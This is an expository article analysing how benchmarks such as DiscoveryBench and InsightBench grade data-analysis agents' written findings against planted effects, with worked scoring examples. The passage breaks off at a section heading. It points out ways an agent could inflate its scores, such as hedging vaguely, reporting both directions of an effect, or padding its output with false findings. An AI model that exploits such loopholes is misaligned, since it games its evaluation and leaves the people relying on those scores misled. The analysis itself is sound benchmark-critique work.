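# Grading the written findings of data-analysis agents against planted effects

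## What a grader has to decide when the true effect is known

A data-analysis agent is a program built around a large language model that writes code, runs it on a dataset, reads the output and chooses what to try next. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes agents by their ability to choose, and uses "assistant" for systems that carry out steps a person has laid down. Some agents start from a question and others from only a table, but both kinds usually report in ordinary sentences. *DeepAnalyze* (2025), for example, presents a model that goes from raw data to an analyst's written report.

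Checking such a report requires knowing the right answer, which is hard to establish with real data. *DISCOVERYBENCH* (2024), a benchmark with 264 tasks from published research, reports that trying to reproduce the published results took up to 90 hours per dataset and that about 30 percent of the attempts failed. Published answers also appear in language models' training data. One model in that benchmark, Llama-3, scored 11.5 out of 100 by guessing from the task description without opening the data, and 12.1 when it wrote and ran analysis code.

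So benchmark builders make their own data. A planted effect is a relationship that the builder writes into the process that generates the dataset. For its 903 synthetic tasks, *DISCOVERYBENCH* used a language model to propose a hypothesis and write a line of code computing the outcome column from other columns. A program then filled the input columns with sampled values, ran the code, added noise, deleted some entries and mixed in irrelevant columns. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which introduced the benchmark OpenHypBench, instead uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one per variable. The builder can rerun the equations with a variable forced to a chosen value.

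### One planted effect, five answers

That paper also supplies the example used from here on. A shop wants to know why customers leave. The planted effect: for all customers, more than 47 days since the last purchase raises the probability of leaving by 6 percentage points, and below 47 days the number of days makes no difference. As an equation,

P(leave) = b + 0.06 × [days > 47]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the chance of leaving for everyone else. Say b is 20 percent. The program draws a number of days for each customer, then flips a coin weighted at 20 or 26 percent. The agent gets the days and the outcomes, buried among dozens of other columns, and never the equation.

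Its free-text statement of what it discovered is a finding. Here are five that an agent might return:

- (A) Customers inactive for over seven weeks are about six points likelier to leave.
- (B) Leaving rises steadily with inactivity.
- (C) Beyond 47 days the rise is 15 points.
- (D) Beyond 47 days leaving falls by six points.
- (E) Inactivity is related to leaving.

Anyone can see that A is right, but a computer can't tell by comparing strings. If the reference sentence is "Beyond 47 days leaving rises by six points", it contains seven of D's eight words but only two of A's thirteen.

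*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats every question as having a set of correct answers. String matching works when that set has one member, but sentences have too many paraphrases to list. Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, handles some paraphrases but tends to miss reversals. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the Czech for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as a pair likely to be scored as highly similar. Those two sentences share a topic, as do D and the planted effect, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic.

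Multiple choice would avoid all this, but the options can give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it reached 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The format is even worse for testing discovery, because an option that mentions 47 days gives away most of what the agent was supposed to find.

The findings therefore have to be read. Human readers are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a judge, a language model that compares a finding with the planted effect and returns a verdict or score, such as 1 for A and 0 for D. Many also give partial credit to a finding that gets some of the planted effect right. In *DISCOVERYBENCH*, a stated relationship earns 100 if it matches the true one exactly, 50 if it is broader but includes the true one, and 0 otherwise.

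### The parts of a claim

To give partial credit, a grader has to divide a claim into parts. *DISCOVERYBENCH* uses three (context, variables, and relationship). *Searching for What Matters* uses five, which suits the example better. The variables are the things the claim relates, and the context is the condition or population for which the claim is said to hold. The direction is whether the outcome rises or falls when the cause increases, and the magnitude is by how much. The functional form is the shape of the relationship, such as a straight line, a threshold, a U, or a pattern that reverses in some subgroup.

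| Part | Planted effect | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | days since purchase, leaving | right | right | right | right | right |
| Context | all customers | right | right | right | right | right |
| Direction | up | right | right | right | wrong | missing |
| Magnitude | 6 points | right | missing | wrong | right | missing |
| Functional form | step at 47 days | right | wrong | right | right | missing |

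Some of these cells required a judgment. None of the five answers names a subgroup, so they are all graded as claims about all customers, which is also the convention in *DISCOVERYBENCH*. Seven weeks is 49 days, which is accepted as close enough. D gets credit for magnitude because *Searching for What Matters* records size as an absolute number and the sign separately. A grader who treated the effect as a single signed number would find D off by twelve points and C by only nine.

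Errors like B's and C's are common in practice. OpenHypBench sorted the 172 planted effects that its own agent, HypAgent, missed. In 119 of them, the agent identified a relevant variable but got the form (87 cases) or the magnitude (32 cases) wrong. A grading rule that is vague about near misses would therefore leave it unclear how to grade most of the misses.

### Which wrong answer is best?

A manager who plans to send vouchers to customers at risk would probably rank the four findings C, B, E, D. C would lead her to act on the right day, though with too large a budget. B would make her worry about customers at day 20 who are in no more danger than anyone else. E would lead her to investigate. D would be disastrous, because she would leave alone exactly the customers she is losing.

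A statistician who won't sign a false statement ranks E first, because it is the only one of the four that contains nothing untrue. Someone who counts the correct parts in the table ranks C and D joint first with four each, then B with three and E with two. D has moved from last place to joint first, although no grader has made a mistake.

Published rubrics split in the same way. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), which compares generated scientific hypotheses with known ones, has the judge count how much of the true hypothesis the answer covers, and treats both missing and wrong content as not covered. D then scores well above E, because it loses only one part and E loses three. The rubric of *MAIL* (2026), a system for generating chemistry hypotheses, puts an answer that contradicts the main idea of the true hypothesis in the bottom band of a five-point scale, along with unrelated answers. D would presumably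 land there, and E, which is vague, would land higher. Both rubrics are for a different kind of hypothesis, so applying them to customer data takes some interpretation, but they clearly treat contradictions differently.

Philosophers have been trying since the 1960s, under the name truthlikeness, to say when one false or incomplete statement is closer to the truth than another, but they have not agreed on a measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) works through a toy case in which the day is hot, rainy and windy. One person says only that it is hot, which is true but vague, like E. Another says it is hot and dry, which is specific and half right. Each statement can be scored by counting the errors in every kind of weather it allows. "Hot" allows four kinds, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, and "hot and dry" allows two, with 1 and 2. The vague truth is closer by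 the average (1 against 1.5), the half-right claim is closer by the sum (3 against 4), and both measures have defenders.

Ordinary readers tend to prefer a precise estimate to a vague one that contains the answer, at least when the precise one misses by little. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which respondents compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The respondents knew that the correct figure was 159, and 90 percent chose the first estimate as better, though only the second contains 159. This preference may not extend to choosing C over E, because 150 is within 6 percent of 159, while C is two and a half times the true effect. Yaniv and Foster also argue that people judge an error against the precision claimed, so they should judge a flat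 "15 points" more harshly than "somewhere between 5 and 25".

Statisticians mostly decline to put the two errors on one scale. *Beyond Power Calculations* recommends that researchers separately calculate the chance that a study's estimate has the wrong sign (a Type S error, as in D) and the factor by which it may exaggerate the effect (a Type M error, which for C is 2.5). A benchmark that gives each finding a single score has to weight one error against the other, and any weighting is a judgment about which errors matter.

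### Same, true, or complete

Graders also differ in whether they check that a finding matches the planted effect, that it is true of the data, or that the agent recovered every effect the builder planted. An agent can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. Finding E is true but doesn't match the planted effect. Finding A is true and does match, but an agent that reports only A when the builder planted eight effects has missed seven.

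A claim that is true but matches no planted effect can be specific, unlike E. Equations interact, so an agent may notice a real consequence of them that the builder never wrote down. *Searching for What Matters* counts such a claim toward precision but not recall if it holds up when the evaluator tests it.

Precision is the share of an agent's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of planted effects it recovered. An agent that submits ten findings, four of which match four different effects out of eight planted, has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent that recovers every planted effect still gets a low F1 if it also submits a hundred wrong findings. If two of the first agent's six other findings are true but unplanted, its score depends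 on the definition of "correct". Precision stays at 0.4 if "correct" means "same as planted", but the same output has a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.55 if it means "true".

Two more measures, raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, compare one grader with another. Raw agreement can be high by chance when both graders accept nearly everything. If two graders each accept 90 of 100 findings at random, they will agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. Those two graders have a kappa of (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18, which is 0. Two graders who each accept half the findings and agree on 80 of 100 have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, which is 0.6.

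Rank correlation measures how similarly two graders order the same agents, not whether they agree on individual findings. If they order four agents identically except for swapping the top two, Spearman's rho is 0.8 and Kendall's tau is 0.67. Both values look respectable even though the graders disagree about which agent is best.

### From an equation to a sentence

Knowing the correct answer helps a grader. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3, a large model, grade answers to competition mathematics problems. Its chance-corrected agreement with the true grades, measured by Scott's pi (similar to kappa), was 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97 when given the correct answer. But the answer to a mathematics problem is usually one expression, so the judge only has to check whether two expressions are equivalent. A planted effect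 is an equation and a finding is a sentence, so somebody has to translate one into the other before comparing them.

The translation loses meaning in both directions. If 20 percent of customers leave at baseline, "six percent likelier to leave" could mean that 26 percent leave (six percentage points more) or that 21.2 percent do (six percent of 20 more). "Likelier to leave" could also mean only that inactive customers leave more often, or that inactivity causes them to leave, which is the effect the builder planted. "Steadily" in B could mean in a straight line or just that the curve never turns down, and B is true on that looser reading.

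Sampling error can also make the measured effect differ from the planted one. In a table of 1,000 customers, half of them past day 47, the measured difference in leaving rates between the two halves has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. An agent that reports a difference of nine points may have calculated it correctly, in which case its finding is true of the table but wrong about the equation that generated it. The grader has to know which of the two it is grading against.

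Most benchmarks translate the equation into a reference sentence once and have the judge compare the finding with that sentence. The other way is to translate the finding into predictions and check those. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) uses a separate language model to read the hypothesis and estimate which way the outcome would move in a series of comparisons. The model gives probabilities instead of a single direction because a hypothesis may leave some of its consequences open. If the hypothesis is E and the comparison is a customer going from day 30 to day 60, the model can do little more than divide the probability between a rise and a fall.

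## DiscoveryBench: scoring context, variables and relationship separately

DiscoveryBench, from the Allen Institute for AI and two partner organizations, grades by comparing sentences. It assumes that any finding can take the form "under context c, variables v have relationship r". A judge grades each of the three parts, and a program multiplies the grades into a single number, the Hypothesis Match Score. The separate grades help explain a low score by indicating whether the agent looked at the wrong customers, the wrong columns or the wrong pattern. However, splitting the rubric may not make the judge more accurate.

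DiscoveryBench also uses the three parts to write its questions. Each question leaves out one part of a true hypothesis, and the agent has to supply it. One hypothesis is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on finishing college for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). The agent has to say how the effect for women compares with the effect for men. The question states the context and the variables, so the agent only has to find the relationship.

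### Real tasks and planted ones

The 264 real tasks are based on more than 20 published papers in six fields, including sociology, biology and economics. For some tasks, the designers repeated published analyses of well-known public datasets. For others, they started from papers with shared code. They went through 785 entries in Zenodo, a public research repository, shortlisted 14 and kept 3. When they noticed a relationship that the data supported but the paper had not reported, they added it as a task too.

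The planted effects are in the 903 synthetic tasks, which cover 48 topics. A language model writes code that computes an outcome column from other columns. It can then write code that computes one of those columns from further columns, and so on, which produces a tree. In the paper's example, the visibility of a galaxy depends on its distance and color, and its color depends on its size and the density of its stars. The designers make a task harder by deleting the columns in the middle of the tree. In the shop example, a program might compute the days since a customer's last purchase from how often the customer opens the newsletter, and then use the days to compute whether the customer leaves. If the days column is deleted, the agent has to find the link between opening the newsletter and leaving without it. Each task has a difficulty level from 1 to 4.

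The judge isn't given that code. It compares the agent's finding with the sentence that the language model wrote. The paper describes a step that repairs code that fails to run, but none that checks whether the code and the sentence agree. Suppose the sentence is "leaving rises with inactivity" and the code adds six points after day 47. An agent that reports this exact jump is correct and more specific than the reference, but the judge has no option for that. Its three options for grading a relationship are "very similar", "similar but more general" and "different", so it would have to choose between the first and the last.

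### Computing the match score

The original judge was a version of GPT-4. The scoring goes like this:

1. The judge splits the reference sentence and the agent's finding, independently of each other, into sub-hypotheses. Each gets its own context, variables and relationship.
2. It pairs up sub-hypotheses whose contexts mean the same thing. The program computes an F1 from the number of pairs, treating contexts the agent missed as lost recall and contexts it added as lost precision.
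3. Within each pair, the judge counts the variables on either side and the variables they share, allowing for paraphrase. That gives a second F1.
4. Also within each pair, it compares the relationships. "Very similar" earns 100, "similar but more general" earns 50, and "different" earns 0.

The final score, from 0 to 100, is

HMS = context F1 × mean over matched pairs of (variable F1 × relationship score)

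Suppose the shop has a second planted effect that applies only to customers on a yearly contract. The reference now has two sub-hypotheses, one about all customers and one about contract holders. An agent reports only that, for customers in general, leaving is related to days since the last purchase and to region, when region is in fact unrelated to leaving.

The agent's one context matches one of the two planted contexts, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and the context F1 is 0.667. The agent names three variables (leaving, days and region), including both variables in the planted effect, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and the variable F1 is 0.8. "Related" is vaguer than the planted step, so the relationship score is 50. The overall score is 0.667 × 0.8 × 50 = 26.7.

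That score is low for an agent that found a real cause and made one false addition. Because the three grades are multiplied, three middling grades produce a poor score, and a zero on any of them produces a zero overall. In the 2024 results, only 44.2 percent of the best model's answers on the real tasks had a context grade and a combined variable-and-relationship grade that were both above zero. The rest scored zero. HypoBench, a later benchmark, multiplies only two factors.

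The variable grade, by contrast, can be generous, because the outcome counts as a variable and is usually given in the question. Suppose an agent blames the wrong cause and reports that customers who phone support often are more likely to leave. One of its two variables is right, so its variable F1 is 0.5. According to the paper's text, the judge should grade the relationship with reference to the planted variables, so this finding should get 0. But the question in the printed prompt is only whether the two hypotheses exhibit the same relation. A judge that reduces both to "positive" could answer yes and award 50 points to a finding that names the wrong cause.

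If the agent provides a workflow describing the steps it took, the judge receives that too. An agent that writes a vague sentence and a detailed workflow may therefore get credit for things the sentence leaves out.

### A ladder with no rung for size

To help the judge decide whether one relationship is more general than another, the prompt includes an example ordering from general to specific. It runs from "there exists a relationship" through "positive relationship" and "positive AND (linear OR quadratic)" to "positive AND linear". None of these mentions magnitude, but the same prompt includes "surged by ~10x", from a sentence about crane populations, as an example of a relation, which suggests that the judge should also compare size.

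Findings A to E, from the first section, each concern all customers and name the right two variables. If the judge treats the 47-day threshold as part of the relationship, all five findings get perfect context and variable scores, so their results depend only on the relationship score.

| Finding | Likely verdict on the relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: about six points likelier after seven weeks | very similar | 100 |
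| B: rises steadily | different, or more general if "steadily" only means "never falls" | 0 or 50 |
| C: 15 points after day 47 | very similar if size is ignored, different if it counts | 100 or 0 |
| D: falls by six points after day 47 | different | 0 |
| E: is related | more general | 50 |

Only two grades among the wrong answers are settled: E gets 50 and D gets 0. They match the statistician's ranking from the first section, which puts a vague truth above a specific falsehood. Whether the grades also match the manager's ranking depends on C. A judge that ignores size gives C full marks, the same as A. A judge that counts size can only label C "different", because 15 points isn't a more general version of six. C then gets 0, the same as D, although the manager would rank C best of the four and D worst.

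The ladder has four rungs, but the score has only three values. "Related" and "positively related" both score 50 because both are more general than the planted step, so stating the direction gains nothing and risks a zero. Stating the full relationship scores 100 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong, so an agent that is less than 50 percent sure of the details does better on average to say only that a relationship exists. The task instructions call for answers as specific as the data allow, but the scoring rewards specificity only for agents that are usually right.

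### Is "over 47 days" a context or a relationship?

All those grades assumed that the threshold belongs to the relationship, but the paper's definitions also allow it to be part of the context. They list "for men over the age of 30" as a context and "piecewise conditionals" as a kind of relationship, and a step at 47 days fits either. One could say that risk steps up after 47 days of inactivity for all customers, or that risk is higher for customers inactive for more than 47 days.

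An example in the paper suggests that a range of a variable's values counts as context. It hypothesizes that a product's popularity rises with age among men under 20 and falls with age among those over 40. The designers split this into two sub-hypotheses and made "men younger than 20" the context of one, although age is also the variable that predicts popularity. A judge that handled the shop the same way would split the planted effect at day 47 into a part with higher risk and a part with no effect.

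The choice changes the scores a good deal, even if the judge reads the threshold the same way in the finding as in the reference:

| Finding | Threshold read as relationship | Threshold read as context | Split into two contexts, above and below day 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| B | 0 or 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 | 0 or 67 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0 |

E drops from 50 to 0 when the planted context becomes "over 47 days". E mentions no threshold, so its context is "all customers", which doesn't match, and the judge never compares the relationships. A drops to 67 in the last column because it covers only one of the two contexts, leaving out customers below the threshold.

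A can even score zero, although it is correct. The judge splits the reference and the finding independently, so it may put the threshold under relationship in the reference and under context in the finding, and the contexts then differ. The judge is given both full sentences when it matches contexts, so it may detect that they are equivalent, but its task at that step is to decide whether the contexts match.

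How often this happens is unknown, but one check gives a hint. In *GenoMAS*, Liu, Li and Wang (2025) ran the official scoring code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and scored the reference hypotheses against themselves. The hypotheses got 85 out of 100. Because the answers were identical to the references, the missing 15 points come from the grading. Inconsistent splitting would cause this kind of loss, though Liu and colleagues don't break the figure down. They describe the judge as well calibrated based on this score, and 85 may be good enough for comparing agents.

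### What the scores have been

*DISCOVERYBENCH* reports in its abstract that the best system scored 25 percent. That system, Reflexion, tries a task, receives its actual match score, and tries again, up to three times. No agent has access to that score in real use. Without it, the best result on the real tasks was 16.3, from an agent that writes all its code in one go. These 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the patterns in them are still instructive.

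| Agent and tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4 preview | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without data, real | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| Code in one go, real | 15.5 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| Code in one go, synthetic | 14.1 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Retries with the true score, real | 24.5 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Retries with the true score, synthetic | 15.7 | 12.9 | 23.2 |

Llama-3 did about as well without the data as with it. GPT-4o scored zero without the data because it refused to guess, so its score doesn't show that the questions were impossible to guess. A no-data baseline depends on whether the model will guess as well as on how much of the answer the question reveals.

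Overall scores were similar on the real and synthetic tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that the synthetic tasks capture the complexity of real work. But similar averages are weak evidence that two sets of tasks measure the same thing. Among agents that write code in one go, the GPT-4 preview came first on real tasks and last on synthetic ones, though this may be chance, since the differences are a few points and have no error bars.

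*ASTABENCH* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eleven benchmarks for research agents, reports newer scores on DiscoveryBench's real tasks, with 239 for testing and 25 for development. The best score was 33.7 ± 5.1, for OpenAI's o3 model in ReAct, a simple loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 30.5 in the same loop. The 95 percent intervals overlap too much to show which of these agents is best, although a task-by-task comparison might.

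The interval of ±5.1 on 239 tasks implies that scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 40 points. With a mean of 34 on a scale from 0 to 100, that is only possible if many answers score at or near zero and a fair number score very high. The match score therefore seems to behave much like a pass-or-fail grade, even though it allows partial credit.

*Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, 2026) reports a higher score, 37.27, for a system that combines a ReAct agent's output with evidence that a language model reads directly from the tables. The paper compares this with the 33.7, but its score covers 186 of the problems and appears to come from a different judge. The agents identified contexts and variables better than relationships. A version that only read the tables, without fitting statistical models, was competitive on five of the datasets. One of those five requires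 almost no analysis, since it consists of six files with two rows and two columns each.

All of these results predate the models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

### Which judge, and who checked it?

It is unclear which model produces the official grades. Both *DISCOVERYBENCH* and Bragg and colleagues name gpt-4-preview-0125. Liu and colleagues give the original judge as gpt-4-1106-preview, an earlier version. Gliozzo and colleagues, who say they followed the Bragg team's protocol, used GPT-4o, which they call the default. Perhaps the default in the code changed, or never matched the paper. Two published scores may therefore come from different graders even when both teams say they followed the standard procedure.

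The choice matters because Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o in the same scoring code and found it "badly miscalibrated". They give no figures, and their setup may have differed from Gliozzo and colleagues'. Their finding therefore doesn't discredit the 37.27, but it does make that result hard to compare with any other.

Comparing the judge with human graders would help, but neither the 2024 paper that introduced the score nor Bragg and colleagues report such a comparison for this benchmark. Bragg and colleagues did run one for another part of their suite, which grades long answers to scientific questions. Experts ranked answers from several systems, and the resulting order of the systems agreed only moderately with the judge's (Kendall's tau of 0.467). Tau rose to 0.8 after the researchers left out one product that the experts consistently disliked. That benchmark has its own rubric and judge,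 so the result is weak evidence about the Hypothesis Match Score, but it does show that this kind of check is feasible and can reveal a problem.

### Questions that contain the answer

The most revealing re-run is by Liu and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about a team of agents for analyzing gene data. To see whether the agents worked on other kinds of data, they tested them on the benchmark's 20 public biology tasks, which concern the evolution of freshwater fish and the spread of non-native plants. The original judge was no longer available, so they graded every method with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged three runs of the judge per task because a single run was noisy by about 5 points.

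They also included a baseline that answers without doing any analysis. It scored about 70 on nine of the 20 tasks and about 1.5 on the other eleven. The questions for those nine tasks name the variables and sometimes the direction of the relationship, so a model can earn most of the points by turning the question into a statement. Averaged over all 20 tasks, the baseline would get about 32. The best score in the 2025 suite was 33.7, which is uncomfortably close, although the judge and the mix of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

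This suggests another explanation for Llama-3's success without data. The 2024 paper presents its no-data test as a measure of how much a model has memorized from published work, but a model that has never seen the published work can still repeat the question. In the college example, the question supplies the context and the variables, so an agent that answers "the effect differs between women and men" could reasonably get 50 points for a correct but general relationship. If it guesses "larger for women", it gets 100, provided the judge doesn't require the coefficients, and a random guess at the direction would be right half the time. The 2024 paper found that agents did best on questions asking for a relationship and attributed this to a smaller space of possible answers, but leakage from the question would have the same effect.

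On the eleven tasks that required analysis, the scores were as follows.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system of Liu and colleagues | 29.4 |
| Same system without code review | 30.3 |
| Same system without guided planning | 11.1 |
| Code with automatic debugging | 13.6 |
| The benchmark's own coding agent | 8.1 |
| No analysis | 1.5 |

The bottom row is low because Liu and colleagues chose eleven tasks that the no-analysis baseline had failed. The comparison between the other rows is fairer. They point out that their lead of about 16 points over automatic debugging is much larger than the noise in the judge's scores. But with eleven tasks, solving one outright adds about nine points to the average, so the lead amounts to fewer than two tasks. If scores vary between these tasks as much as they did in the larger suite, each average has a standard error of around 12 points, which running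 the judge three times does not reduce.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, also wrote the code for every method in the table, so it was grading its own answers. That shouldn't favor one row over another, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an independent judge would have been better. They couldn't get one to work because GPT-4o had calibration trouble, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to return verdicts in the format the scoring code requires. They warn that because they changed the judge, their scores can be compared with each other but not with published scores.

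All these re-runs used the real tasks. For the 903 synthetic tasks, which have the planted effects, the 2024 paper gives no score for guessing without the data. That score would be useful because the designers wrote those questions in the same way, hiding one part of the hypothesis and stating the rest. A language model also made up the effects from its general knowledge of each topic, so another language model might guess a fair number of them from the column names.

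## InsightBench and InsightEval: rating the similarity of whole findings

InsightBench's judge rates each finding as a whole, scoring how close the agent's sentence is to a reference sentence on a scale from 1 to 10. The task is also more open than in DiscoveryBench. The agent gets a table and a broad goal, chooses its own questions, and returns a list of findings and a summary. The grading rule therefore has to work for lists that contain repeats and mistakes and may be longer than the list of correct answers.

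### Trends written into business tables

Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, built 100 tables of 500 rows each, with 475 reference insights for agents to find. They took the column layouts from ServiceNow, a company whose software tracks things like IT incidents, expenses and equipment, and made up the contents. To plant a trend, they computed one column from another. In one table of IT incidents, the time it takes to resolve an incident is

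resolution time = 1 + slope × days since the start of the data

With a slope of 0.1, an incident opened on the first day takes 1 unit of time and one opened on day 100 takes 11. The team filled other columns by random sampling and used GPT-4 to write the text fields.

Expert annotators then wrote a worked analysis of each table, with a series of questions and an insight for each question. Some insights describe what happened or explain why, while others forecast what will happen or recommend what to do. Therefore, only some of the 475 insights are planted effects in the strict sense. A forecast may follow from a planted trend, but an equation alone cannot establish that a recommendation is right.

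### The best-match average

For each reference insight, the program takes the highest rating that any of the agent's findings earns against it. It then averages these over all the reference insights:

score = (1 / |GT|) × Σ<sub>gt in GT</sub> max<sub>a in A</sub> M(gt, a)

GT is the set of reference insights, A is the agent's list of findings, and M is the judge's rating, rescaled so that the top rating is 1. The paper prints "argmax" where this formula has "max". That is clearly a mistake, because argmax would return the best-rated finding itself, which can't be averaged, instead of its rating.

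Suppose the shop has three planted effects and an agent returns three findings. The ratings below are invented.

| Planted effect | "Leaving rises steadily with inactivity" | "Monthly customers leave more than yearly ones" | "Leaving is highest in the north" | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving steps up after 47 days | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Yearly contracts reduce leaving | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
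| Support calls increase leaving | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The score is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.57. The finding about the north is false, but deleting it wouldn't change the score. In general, false findings never lower the score, because a new finding only adds one number to each row, and adding a number can't lower the row's maximum.

Wrong findings can even raise the score. Suppose the agent adds that customers who call support are *less* likely to leave, the reverse of the third effect. If the judge gives this 0.5 for being on the right topic, the score rises to 0.63. An agent that can't tell which way an effect goes therefore scores best by reporting both directions.

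One finding can also earn credit for more than one planted effect. The finding about inactivity earns 0.6 in the first row and another 0.3 in the third, although it has nothing to do with support calls. Irrelevant findings earn credit in practice too. In one of Sahu and colleagues' sample ratings, the reference links training hours to employee performance, but the finding gives only the length of the training program and the number of people in it. The judge labeled this finding irrelevant and gave it 0.11. Another irrelevant finding got 0.18.

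Sahu and colleagues considered a method that requires fewer ratings, in which the judge first matches each reference insight to one finding and then rates only that pair. The judge often chose the wrong finding. For the insight that an employee called Fred Luddy was assigned far more incidents than others, it chose a finding about the busiest team over one that Luddy had 385 incidents. Rating every pair avoids this kind of mistake, which is a good reason to use the maximum rating.

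*DRBench* (2025), which hides insights in company documents instead of tables, partly fixes the problem of false findings. Its judge reads only the first k findings, where k is the number of true insights plus five. Without this limit, an agent could reach 100 percent recall by copying its sources into the report. An agent can still include five wrong findings without lowering its recall. Other benchmarks have kept the formula without mentioning a limit, including *MedInsightBench* (2025), which applies it to findings about pathology images.

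### One rating for five answers

In the prompt, the judge plays a high-school teacher who rates how close the answer is to the reference, where 10 means they are the same. The prompt doesn't mention direction, magnitude or context, so the judge decides how much each counts.

Sahu and colleagues also report ROUGE-1, an older measure that counts the words two texts share. The table below gives the ROUGE-1 F1 scores for findings A to E against the reference "Beyond 47 days leaving rises by six points".

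| Finding | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| A: about six points likelier after seven weeks | 0.19 |
| B: rises steadily | 0.31 |
| C: 15 points after 47 days | 0.50 |
| D: falls by six points after 47 days | 0.88 |
| E: is related | 0.15 |

ROUGE-1 ranks the worst answer first and the correct one fourth. The judge should give A a high rating, although perhaps not a perfect one. In another sample rating, the reference is that asset costs are significantly higher in the HR department. The finding being graded agreed with this and gave the averages, $4,874 against $1,967 elsewhere, and it got 0.81. The judge's explanation was that the finding used "significant" in a general rather than a statistical sense, but the reference uses the word in the same way.

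D's rating is the hardest to predict because its text is nearly identical to the reference but makes the opposite claim. A judge could follow the instructions and give it an 8 for matching the topic, threshold and number, or a 1 for being wrong. DiscoveryBench's judge has to label D's relationship "different", which earns 0, but here a rating of 0.5 could belong to B, C, D or E.

C may do well, because some evidence suggests that wrong or missing numbers lower the rating only a little. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) reused InsightBench's score on six government datasets, with GPT-4o as judge and expert reports as the reference. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade 280 pairs of findings and references from 1 to 5, separately for topic, main argument, names and numbers. The agents did fairly well on topic and worse on argument and names, and none of their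 findings reached 3 for numbers. Yet the paper's example ratings of whole findings go up to 0.78, for a finding about radon in Canadian homes.

### A judge with fixed weights

G-Eval grades text by prompting GPT-4, and earlier work had found that its ratings agree well with people's on tasks such as summarization. Sahu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70b, a model that anyone can download, and called the result LLaMA-3-Eval. This avoids fees, and they also wanted a judge whose weights stay fixed, because a company can update the model behind a paid service at any time and the same finding might then get a different rating.

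InsightBench compared the two judges on the first ten tables, using its own agent, AgentPoirot, which writes questions about a table, answers them with code and asks follow-ups. The table below gives the paper's main results on all 100 tables, including those for Pandas Agent, an existing tool from the company LangChain.

| Agent and model | G-Eval, 10 tables | LLaMA-3-Eval, 10 tables | LLaMA-3-Eval, 100 tables | ROUGE-1, 100 tables |
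|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot, GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| AgentPoirot, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Pandas Agent, GPT-4o | – | – | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| AgentPoirot, Llama-3-70b | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| AgentPoirot, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both judges score the two stronger models above the two weaker ones, by similar margins. Ten tables can't show much more than that, since the scores within each pair differ by 0.02 or less, which is about the standard deviation between repeated runs. All four rows with a G-Eval score are for the same agent, so the comparison doesn't test whether the judges agree that AgentPoirot beats Pandas Agent.

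ROUGE-1 ranks the five rows in nearly the reverse order of LLaMA-3-Eval (Spearman's rho = −0.6), though its scores are so close together that the reversal could be noise. The paper states that AgentPoirot outperforms Pandas Agent on both measures, but for ROUGE-1 this is true only of the summaries.

A judge model with fixed weights only helps if other people use it. ServiceNow's code page, *Insight-Bench*, lets users choose LLaMA-3-Eval or G-Eval. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used G-Eval for a new comparison on the same 100 tables and reported 0.33 for AgentPoirot and 0.31 for Pandas Agent, both running on GPT-4o. The order is the same as before, but the scores are far lower and the gap has shrunk from 0.06 to less than 0.02. The change of judge probably doesn't explain all of this, since Sahu and colleagues' own G-Eval run gave AgentPoirot 0.53, though only on ten tables.

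The DataSage comparison also includes GPT-4o with no tools, given only a description of the table and the goal. It scored 0.28, while the best system scored 0.35, so GPT-4o achieved most of the best score without running any analysis. Partial credit for on-topic guesses could explain this, although the description may also have contained useful statistics.

### Changing the size of a planted trend

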